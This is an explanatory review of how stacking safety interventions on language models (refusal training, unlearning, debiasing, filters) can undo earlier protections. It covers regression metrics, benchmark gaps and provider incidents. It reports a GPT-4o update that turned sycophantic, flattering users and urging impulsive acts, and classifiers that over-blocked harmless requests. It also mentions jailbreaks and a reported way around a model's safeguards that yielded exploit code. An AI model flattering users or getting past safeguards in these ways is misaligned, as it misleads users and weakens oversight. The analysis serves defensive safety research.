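# Sequential composition of safety interventions in large language models, and why defense benchmarks miss it

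## What it means to apply safety interventions in sequence

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. A safety intervention is any change to the model, or to the system around it, intended to lower a risk. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, erasing private data from it, and putting a filter in front of it. A model in public use can receive many interventions over the years. Sequential composition means applying one intervention to a model that earlier interventions have changed.

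Suppose a company trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests, tests it and releases it. Later, a man asks the company to delete his personal details, which the model learned from its training text and can recite. He may have a legal right to this, as *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites European and Californian rules that give people a right to be forgotten. The cleanest remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch without his data, but *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) notes that rising training costs rule this out. The company instead trains the existing model a little further to make it forget the details, which researchers call unlearning. This changes weights that the refusals also depend on, so the refusal training may not survive.

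A later intervention may undo part of an earlier one's effect. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied safety training and then unlearning to a small Llama model. The share of harmful answers to a set of dangerous prompts fell from 65 to 47 percent after the safety training, then rose to 51 percent after the unlearning.

Much safety research never reaches this question because researchers take a model with no other added defenses, apply their own method, measure the risk it targets and stop. This design relies on the one-shot assumption, which is that a defense (a safety intervention with a stated target risk, as research papers test it) is applied to a model once and alone, and that nothing follows it. A one-shot test of the safety training above would give 47 percent, and one of the unlearning would measure how much private text the model still recites. Both results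 could be correct, and the company would still not know that the model it now serves gives harmful answers to 51 percent of those prompts.

Some notation from Meng and colleagues makes the problem easier to handle. M0 is the model at the start, D1 the first defense and D2 the second. Then

M1 = D1(M0)

M2 = D2(M1) = D2(D1(M0))

Each M is a checkpoint, a saved state of the weights. In the example, M1 is the model at release, and D2 is a patch, an intervention that a provider makes after release in response to a newly found fault or demand. M0 is usually not a raw model. Meng and colleagues started from models already tuned to follow instructions, so "undefended" means only "before the defenses under study".

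### Three ways of combining interventions

The company in the example updated the model's weights twice, training M0 into M1 and then M1 into M2. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the engineers want. The loss for the second step covers that step's goals. Unless engineers add a term for refusals, the loss doesn't reflect any weakening of them, so the update can in principle damage any earlier protection that depends on the weights. Engineers often add a "retain" term, computed on text whose handling should stay the same, but it protects only the behavior that text covers. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that using unlearning to lower refusals on one topic also lowered refusals on other topics. The experiment didn't involve deleting personal data, so it doesn't settle the company's case, but it gives reason to doubt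 that an update with a narrow target has only narrow effects.

In joint training, engineers train a model on several objectives in one run, either adding the losses together or alternating between them. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) alternated to remove hazardous knowledge of both biology and computer security from a model: one update on biology, one on computer security, then biology again. The objectives still compete, but damage to either one counts as an error, which training corrects for during the run. Anything left out of the combined loss lacks this protection. Li and colleagues kept a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a broad knowledge test nearly level (58.5 percent before, 57.0 after), but the model lost much of its harmless introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

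Joint training also has a more practical limit. The company has to know all its goals when the run begins, but the deletion request came after release. The company could mix its old refusal data into the unlearning run, and perhaps it should, but it would need to have kept that data and to decide which of its earlier interventions to include.

The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and add a runtime layer, which is a filter, monitor or instruction that acts around the model while people use it. *AISafetyLab* (2025), a software framework for testing defenses, sorts these layers by whether they modify the user's input, guide the model's choice of words as it writes, or monitor the finished output. A runtime layer cannot erase the refusal training because it does not change the weights, so switching it off restores M1 exactly. The layer can still make the service worse. A filter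 may block harmless questions, and an instruction to be as helpful as possible may lead the model to give answers it would otherwise have refused.

A runtime layer also doesn't remove information from the model. If the company answers the deletion request with a filter on the man's name, his details stay in the weights, and someone who gets past the filter can still extract them. Dorna and colleagues write that this sort of prompt-based forgetting does not scale as deletion requests increase, which is one reason most unlearning research modifies the weights.

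### Six methods that change the weights

The experiments on sequences use a fairly small set of methods. Six appear repeatedly, of which two target harmful answers, two target leaks of memorized text, and two target stereotyping.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method that goes by the initials DPO. It starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For a single pair the loss is

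−log σ(β(a − b))

where a is the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy, b is the same quantity for the rejected answer, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β governs how far the model may drift from the reference. Used as a safety defense, DPO takes a safe answer as the preferred one and an unsafe answer as the rejected one.

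Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past its refusals. Searching for such wordings during training is slow, so Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They shift the embeddings slightly in the direction that makes a harmful answer most likely, then train the model to refuse despite the shift. This takes 1/299 of the computation used by an earlier method that searched for actual strings of text. CAT is a small case of joint training, since it adds a second loss on ordinary helpful conversation. Earlier work had found that without such a loss a model can come to refuse every prompt, the extreme form of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

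The crudest way to unlearn a text is to run training backwards on it, so that the model gets steadily worse at predicting it. Zhang and colleagues showed that this push never lets up, and that the model soon writes gibberish on everything. Their replacement, negative preference optimization (NPO), keeps only the rejected half of DPO: the text to forget plays the rejected answer, and there is no preferred one. The loss becomes

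−(2/β) log σ(−βb)

and the push fades as the text becomes improbable, which is why NPO does far less damage to the rest of the model.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from the WMDP project of Li and colleagues, changes the model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the representations of the text to forget toward a random vector while keeping those of other text close to the original model's. RMU has the same goal as NPO, but its method and side effects are different. Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. RMU came second overall and NPO well behind it, but NPO kept nearly all of the model's general usefulness (0.99 on a scale to 1) while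 RMU kept much less (0.61). Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

As Meng and colleagues describe them, both debiasing methods learn from StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations. Unbias trains the model to forget the stereotyped associations and, in the same run, to retain the anti-stereotyped ones. Task-vector editing (TV) first trains a copy of the model to be *more* biased, then subtracts a reference checkpoint's weights from the copy's weights. The difference, called the task vector, gives a direction in which bias increases. TV then subtracts a scaled version of this vector from the weights of the model being debiased.

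### Three scores

Meng and colleagues track risk from M0 to M2 using metrics defined so that a higher value always means more risk.

The safety metric is the share of harmful responses, which many papers call the attack success rate. The experimenters give the model 404 dangerous prompts, and a second language model judges whether each answer contains harmful content. Because they kept only prompts that drew harmful answers from the base models, a score of 0.65 does not mean that the model would comply with two thirds of all dangerous requests. The score is much more useful for comparing checkpoints than for estimating how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

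Extraction strength measures how much a model leaks of a text it should have forgotten. The model receives the opening of the text, and the score measures how closely its continuation matches the real ending, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for recitation. The texts come from TOFU and are about invented authors, so the experimenters first had to train every model on them. Dorna and colleagues rated extraction strength the most reliable of twelve unlearning metrics, at 0.85 out of 1, but that rating may not fully apply here. Meng and colleagues define the overlap by ROUGE-L, the longest sequence of matching words in the same order (gaps allowed), and Dorna and colleagues list a ROUGE score separately, at 0.70. Even with a low score, a model can fail to recite a fact that its weights still hold. Dorna and colleagues cite tests in which merely rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly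 unlearned models tenfold.

The stereotype score is the percentage of StereoSet items on which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal is 50. Meng and colleagues convert the score into a risk by dividing its distance from 50 by 50, so a score of 65 gives a risk of 0.30. A score of 35 also gives 0.30, so a debiasing method can raise the measured risk by pushing the score too far below 50.

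### Gain, regression and the Relative Regression Rate

Write S1 for the risk that the first defense targets and S2 for the risk that the second one targets. The gain of the first defense is the amount by which it lowers its own risk:

G1 = S1(M0) − S1(M1)

The gain of the second defense is G2 = S2(M1) − S2(M2). The baseline is M1 because the second defense was applied to that model. A gain measured from M0 would also include any change the first defense had made to S2.

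A regression is a rise in a risk that an earlier intervention had lowered. Its size is S1(M2) − S1(M1). The Relative Regression Rate, or RRR, divides the regression by the first gain:

RRR = [S1(M2) − S1(M1)] / [S1(M0) − S1(M1)]

A hypothetical model gives harmful answers to 0.60 of the test prompts. Refusal training lowers this fraction to 0.20, and a later unlearning step raises it to 0.30. RRR is the regression divided by the first gain, or 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, which means the unlearning step reversed a quarter of the improvement from refusal training.

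The division matters because the same rise in risk can erase a small part of the first defense's gain or most of it. A regression of 0.05 gives an RRR of about 0.13 after a gain of 0.40, but 0.83 after a gain of 0.06. An RRR above 1 means that the model is riskier on that score than it was before either defense. A negative value means that the second defense lowered the first one's target risk even further. When the first gain is close to zero, the ratio becomes meaningless, so Meng and colleagues report the plain difference instead. An RRR is best read together with the raw scores, because losing 0.25 of a large gain raises risk much more than losing 0.25 of a small one.

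A defense conflict requires both a positive RRR, meaning that the earlier defense's target risk goes up, and a positive G2, meaning that the later defense succeeds at its own task. If the later defense raises that risk but also fails at its own task, it is a bad patch, and an ordinary test of the patch would have caught it. The same test would miss a conflict because it only checks whether the later defense does its own job.

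Order can matter too, since D2(D1(M0)) and D1(D2(M0)) are in general different models. Order sensitivity is the difference between the two orders on the same final score. If the invented model above finally scored 0.30 on harmful answers with refusal training first and 0.22 with unlearning first, its order sensitivity would be 0.08. Comparing the RRRs of the two orders would not measure this, because RRR concerns harmful answers when refusal training comes first and leaked text when unlearning comes first.

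## Why most papers test one defense at a time

Papers on combined defenses tend to open by saying that other researchers test defenses one at a time. Meng and colleagues wrote that researchers evaluate defenses almost exclusively in isolation. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, claimed that researchers test jailbreak defenses only in isolation. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, limited the claim to "most existing studies". These papers usually give no count to support the claim, and there seems to be no published tally of defense papers. Surveys and benchmark protocols suggest that the claim is roughly right, but a handful of exceptions suggest that "only" is too strong.

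Testing "in isolation" can mean that a paper applies only one defense or that it measures only one risk, and many papers do both. To find a conflict between defenses, researchers have to apply more than one defense and measure more than one risk in the same study, but several papers have done only one of the two.

### What the surveys record

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), compared 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks. Their table has 13 columns, including the cost of an attack and the agreement between an automated judge and human judges. Fourteen of the 28 works measure how well defenses perform, and five measure whether a defended model stays useful. The table has no column for risks such as privacy leaks and stereotyping. It also has none for combined defenses, so it can't show how many of the 28 works stacked one defense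 on another. This omission suggests that researchers who compare evaluations had not considered stacking as a way in which evaluations differ.

The score that Xu, Hu and colleagues define for defenses has the one-shot assumption built in. The defense success rate is

ν = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate on the undefended model and α_d is the rate after the defense. Take again the hypothetical model whose refusal training lowered harmful answers from 0.60 to 0.20. Its defense success rate is 0.67. When a later unlearning step raises harmful answers to 0.30, the published figure for the refusal training is still 0.67. Anyone could compute the rate again at M2, where it would be 0.50, but the definition includes no second measurement.

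Surveys of unlearning show a similar pattern, with one recent exception. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* covers more than 180 papers, and this 2025 survey groups the field's metrics under memorization, utility, robustness and efficiency. A test of refusals or stereotyping has no obvious place under any of these headings. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, come much closer to what sequences need. They list six kinds of evidence for a claim of removal, and one is persistence, which means that the content stays removed after later updates and interactions. Let V be the remaining influence of the removed content, Q the model's retained usefulness, and D the change in whatever the removal should have left alone. A removal passes only if

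V ≤ ε, Q ≥ η and D ≤ κ

at every observation time, where ε, η and κ are limits that the testers set in advance. (V must also stay under its limit for every route to the content and every attack that they test.) The observation times can extend past later updates, so a model that passes on the day of the unlearning but leaks again after a debiasing step would fail. The limit on D could even catch unlearning that weakens refusals, provided the testers count refusals among the things to leave alone. Having reviewed research up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues conclude that model evaluations do not yet provide enough evidence that removal survives later updates.

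Unlearning researchers sometimes study what happens after they apply their defense. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) reviews experiments in which storing the weights at lower precision, or fine-tuning on unrelated data, brought back removed knowledge. But the later step in these experiments is an attack, a way of saving memory, or ordinary training, rather than another defense.

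The closest available count covers an older kind of model. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) lists eight kinds of protection for machine-learning models, including differential privacy, fairness training and watermarks that prove ownership. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan looked for earlier work on each of the 28 possible pairs and found none for about half of them. Because they counted pairs instead of papers and left out defenses specific to language models, their results can't give the share of language-model papers that test one defense alone. The results do show large gaps in a field that has had longer to fill them.

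### What the standard benchmarks hold fixed

For harmful requests, Luo and Han used two standard tools, JailbreakBench's set of 100 harmful goals and HarmBench's judge model. A researcher picks a chat model, wraps each goal in a jailbreak, collects the answers and has the judge mark each one as harmful or not. To test a defense, the researcher adds it and repeats the procedure. The resulting attack success rate measures only harmful answers, so it would not show a rise in stereotyping or in recited personal details.

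The chat model used in such a test already has other safety measures. Xu, Hu and colleagues list the known ones for the ten models they attacked. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these include guardrails, cleaned pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A paper that adds one defense to this model is therefore testing a late step in a sequence. It treats the defense in isolation because it usually measures only that defense's own target and perhaps general usefulness.

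To test an unlearning method on the TOFU benchmark, researchers start from a model that has learned about invented authors, apply the one method, and score what the model still remembers and how useful it remains. OpenUnlearning, from Dorna and colleagues, collects widely used benchmarks, methods and metrics in one code repository. This makes unlearning methods easier to compare, but the scores still cover only unlearning, not other behaviors such as refusals.

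MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, starts with models trained on news or book text and scores them on six dimensions after unlearning. It comes a little closer to testing a sequence because it includes repeated removal requests to the same model. But every step is still unlearning, and none of the six dimensions covers refusals or bias.

Researchers can use StereoSet to score any checkpoint because it does not specify a starting model or a number of defenses. However, the score measures only stereotyping.

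Researchers can still use the same material to test defenses in sequence. Meng and colleagues built their experiment largely from existing datasets: TOFU, StereoSet and SALAD-Bench, a collection of dangerous prompts. They added a second defense, then tested again for the problem the first was meant to fix.

Many protocols also check general usefulness, but this check will probably miss damage to other protections. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) applied several kinds of change to the same models in sequence and found that general performance was a poor guide to whether the changes worked together. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, most models stayed close to their original scores on a broad knowledge test, including many whose earlier protections had weakened.

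Testing against fixed attacks is a separate weakness of defense papers, because *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that every type of defense remains partly vulnerable once attackers adapt to it.

### Papers that break the pattern

Enough papers combine defenses to make "only in isolation" false. The table lists six that relax at least one of the two habits.

| Work | Defenses or changes applied | What the researchers scored |
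|---|---|---|
| *Gandalf the Red* (2025) | Three defenses, alone and together | Attacks caught, usefulness |
| *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) | 28 defenses, alone and in ensembles | Harmful requests blocked, harmless requests answered |
| Luo and Han | 15 filters and prompt changes, alone and combined | Harmful answers, usefulness |
| Meng, Cong and colleagues | 12 defense strategies, one at a time | Nine risks across safety, fairness and privacy |
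| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | Ten methods of editing, compression and unlearning, in sequence | Edited facts, hazardous knowledge, general knowledge |
| Meng and colleagues | Six defenses that change the weights, in ordered pairs | Harmful answers, leaked text, stereotyping |

In *Gandalf the Red*, each of the three defenses caught some attacks that the other two missed, so the combination worked better than any one alone. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* tested its ensembles on two sizes of LLaVA, an image-and-text model. These two papers and Luo and Han's combine defenses but score only resistance to attack and usefulness. Meng, Cong and colleagues score many risks but test one defense at a time. Kolbeinsson and colleagues apply changes in sequence and score each against its goal, but of their three categories of change, only unlearning is clearly a safety intervention. Of the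 six papers, only *Defenses at Odds* applies a second safety defense and scores the risks that both defenses target.

Larger studies mostly compare defenses with one another. Luo and Han list earlier studies that ran 9 attacks against 7 defenses, 19 against 9, and 9 against 9. These studies all look for the best single defense, and they repeatedly find that none is best against everything. That seems a good reason to test combinations, yet Luo and Han describe their own study as the first to do so systematically. More precisely, then, researchers seldom test defenses together, and when they do, they very seldom score more than one risk.

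### Why researchers work this way

Academic researchers cannot see or reproduce most of what providers do to their models. Of the ten models that Xu, Hu and colleagues attacked, five can be used only by sending text and reading the reply. The providers of two of the ten had not disclosed how they made the model safe. An outsider can put a filter around a closed model but cannot make the model unlearn anything. This may be part of why Luo and Han kept to input filters, prompt changes and output filters, which they call the easiest stages to apply.

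Lack of access does little to explain why most papers test one defense at a time. Anyone with enough computing power can stack interventions on a model whose weights are public, as Meng and colleagues did with six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Lack of access does limit how closely an academic sequence can resemble a real one.

The separation between research communities probably matters more. Kolbeinsson and colleagues observe that different types of intervention are "largely developing independently", each with its own data and measures of success. For example, researchers who edit facts check whether the model gives the new answer, while those who unlearn hazardous knowledge check whether it now fails questions about it. Meng, Cong and colleagues searched three years of defense papers and sorted them by the risk each one targeted, and most fell under safety, fairness or privacy.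 The fact that the papers could be sorted this way suggests that the three areas overlap little.

An unlearning specialist who wants to know whether a model still refuses harmful requests has to learn how jailbreak judges work and where they fail, and then learn the same about bias measures. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also say a lack of shared code has held back tests across categories, and they released a codebase to help. This reason looks the strongest to me because it explains both the missing scores and the missing defenses.

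Leaderboards also encourage isolated tests because methods are comparable only if they start from the same model. If one team starts from an ordinary Llama model and another from a debiased one, the debiasing could explain part of any difference between their results. Results are already hard to compare because they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Luo and Han sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Vicuna, an older chat model, and counted a goal as reached if any attempt drew a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 58 percent with 5 attempts per goal to 83 percent with 15, 94 percent with 36 and 98 percent with 80. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that nobody can yet rank defenses overall, because researchers test them with different attack budgets and assumptions about what an attacker can access.

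Benchmark designers reasonably hold as much fixed as they can, but they could fix a defended starting model just as well as an undefended one. Dorna and colleagues released the checkpoints of all the models they evaluated, so other teams could use any of the unlearned ones as a shared M1 when testing a second defense.

### How many sequences there are

The remaining practical objection is the number of sequences to test. Meng and colleagues used six defenses, two for each of three risks. For each model, that gives 24 ordered pairs of defenses for different risks (6 × 4), 48 sequences of three with one defense per risk (3! × 2³), and 720 orderings of all six (6!). Across six models, the totals are 144, 288 and 4,320.

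Sequences that begin the same way can share training runs, which keeps the number of runs fairly small for short sequences. All 24 pairs build on the same six first-step runs, so a model needs 6 + 24 = 30 runs, compared with 6 for testing each defense alone. Adding the sequences of three brings the total to 78. Covering every order of all six defenses would take 6 + 30 + 120 + 360 + 720 + 720 = 1,956 runs per model.

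Scoring also adds work. Meng and colleagues averaged the harmful-answer rate over three rounds of answers to their 404 dangerous prompts, or 1,212 answers per checkpoint. Scoring one starting model and its 30 defended checkpoints this way would take 37,572 answers, before any test of leaks or stereotypes.

Testing every pair of defenses is feasible on small models. Meng and colleagues ran all 144 pairs, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran 417 compositions. But Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once, so they cannot say how often the same conflict would appear with a different random seed. Repeating each run five times to find out would raise the number of runs per model from 30 to 150. The compute required is therefore a poor reason to skip pairs on small models, but a good reason not to test every long sequence. For a model of commercial size, even 30 runs may take more compute than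 anyone but its provider has.

A quick way to predict which defenses are compatible would remove much of this burden. Under one simple rule, two defenses combine well exactly when they act at different stages, meaning before, during or after training. Duddu and colleagues tested this rule on 30 previously untested combinations and found that its balanced accuracy was 36 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their own rule reached 86 percent. It predicts a conflict when the later defense overrides the earlier one's changes or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For example, some watermarks rely on a planted backdoor, which later training against attacks can suppress. These experiments used classifiers, so their rule may do much worse on language models, where it is harder to know in advance what a defense changes.

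### What isolated tests are good for

The best argument for testing one defense at a time is that if only one thing changes, that change explains any difference in the score. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), for example, tested refusals alone, then a usage limit alone, then both, mostly in front of simple stand-in programs that echo their input. Out of a standard list of ten threats to language-model applications, it credited the refusals with closing two, the usage limit with closing two and the combination with closing one.

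Varying one defense at a time cannot show whether defenses interact or their effects simply add up. For example, a usage limit might make refusals harder to get around because an attacker has fewer chances to rephrase a request.

Isolated tests are most useful when a combination of defenses fails, because they help identify the cause. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then unlearns some private text, and the final model still has an extraction strength of 0.30 on that text. The unlearning method may be weak on this model, or the refusal training may have interfered with it. The company can test this by applying the unlearning method directly to M0. If extraction strength is again 0.30, the method itself is probably at fault, and changing the order is unlikely to help. If it falls to 0.05, the combination is the likely cause.

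A study of ordered pairs also tests each defense in isolation. Meng and colleagues apply each of the six defenses first, so the six M1 checkpoints show what each defense does alone. The 24 pairs start from those same checkpoints.

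## How providers change the safeguards of a released model

Research on sequences of defenses starts from the claim that providers typically add new safeguards by training an already defended model further. Meng and colleagues argue that providers do this because retraining from scratch for every new risk would cost too much. They cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as evidence, interpreting them to mean that safeguards should change as models become more capable. But a company could change its safeguards without training a released model further, for example by adding a filter. Companies' accounts of specific updates are better evidence of how they change safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published several since 2025.

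### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built the update and why its tests missed the problem.

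OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For each update, engineers often test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before launch. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe, and liked by users. The model's final behavior depends on how much each signal counts.

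The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. Each new signal counts for a quarter of the total reward, and the primary signal makes up the rest. With one new signal, the honest answer still leads:

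0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075

With both new signals, it falls behind:

0.50 × 0.2 − 0.50 × 0.3 = −0.05

The model would pass a test for flattery with either new signal alone but fail it with both. The real case was more complicated, since not all the changes were reward signals and OpenAI gives no figures for their effects.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the automated tests of its behavior generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial was a weak check. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get that kind of approval. Some expert testers said the model felt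 slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message, and it says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback presumably also undid whatever the update had improved. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to training, system prompts and guardrails. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment process.

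This is a case of failed composition, but it doesn't meet the definition of a defense conflict. Fresher data and better memory are product improvements, not defenses, and OpenAI combined the changes in one update instead of applying them one after another. The explanation is tentative because OpenAI doesn't report removing the changes one at a time to see which mattered. It also doesn't publish sycophancy scores from before and after the update, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection the model lost.

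### An update with scores from before and after

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's answers. The company gave the model more post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

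OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from August 15. For most of the tests, a language model checks whether each answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of answers that don't. Higher is therefore better, except for the hallucination rate in the last row of this selection:

| Test | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
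| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Hallucination rate | 0.49 | 0.52 |

OpenAI chose difficult prompts, so these scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. The comparison is still close to a test of sequential composition, because it covers many risks that the update did not target. The results are mostly reassuring, since scores improved in 12 of the 13 content categories and on all four jailbreak tests.

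Extremism was the only content category that got worse, with the share of bad answers rising from 6.7 to 7.5 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, so this could be chance. The rise in hallucinations is less likely to be chance, because it was measured on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, where a rate near one half has a sampling error of roughly 0.008. The share of correct answers also fell, from 0.46 to 0.44. However, the two versions are seven weeks apart, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the update contained anything besides the work on distress, so that work may not have caused these changes.

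These scores are also not enough to calculate a Relative Regression Rate, because OpenAI does not report how the model behaved before its earlier safety training. The decline on extremism may have reversed anywhere from a small part to most of that training's gain.

It is even harder to tell which part of the update helped users. OpenAI estimates that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65 percent as it rolled out the new model and additional safeguards, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of hotlines and rerouting.

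OpenAI also released the August version before the tests for mental health and emotional reliance existed. It later ran them on that version, which scored 0.273 on mental health. Its standard safety tests for new models now include emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. As with sycophancy, OpenAI added the tests after it had found the problem, so it runs more tests on each new update than on the last, but mostly for faults that someone has already noticed.

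Routing also makes testing harder. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, described a routing system that the company began testing in September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation turns to a sensitive topic, ChatGPT may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. It chooses the model for each message and tells users which one is active if they ask. One conversation can therefore involve several models with different safety training. A test of any one checkpoint would miss faults in the router, such as failing to detect a user's distress.

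### Changes to the system prompt

A provider can change a system prompt within hours and undo the change just as easily, so prompts are useful when a fix in training would come too late. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins.

The habit of mentioning goblins came from training a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. One reward signal for this personality tended to favor answers with creature words. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. During training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's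 coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction that suppresses the habit but leaves it in the model's weights, and published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

Prompt changes can also combine badly. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding tool, telling the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal tests had found no regressions. But together with other prompt changes, the instruction made the model's coding worse. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it. The company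 now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Two other changes made the fault harder to find. In March, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and it later introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The problems affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. An unrelated change to the display also hid the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. None of this concerned safety, but a provider investigating a weakened safeguard could face the same difficulty.

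### How Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Much of Fable 5's protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It also passed on some attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

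Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had announced the previous month that he was joining Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic replaced another safeguard within 48 hours. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the launch documents, in which Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at helping develop advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal representations as it ran, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It then dropped the plan and sent these requests to Opus 4.8 also, but let users see the switch.

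The fine-tuning method is the closest match to D2(D1(M0)) in these accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would probably have meant training extra weights for a model that had already received its safety training. But Anthropic named it only as one option, and the passage doesn't show that the company ever used it.

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both new models, which required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says it tested less capable models,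 including some already public, and found they could do the same.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The main change was a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The announcement describes no change to the model's weights.

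Anthropic also proposed scoring new jailbreaks to decide how urgently to respond to them. The score would depend on how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily someone could find it. For the most severe cases, the company says it will begin deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it confirms the severity, which leaves little time to check other safeguards.

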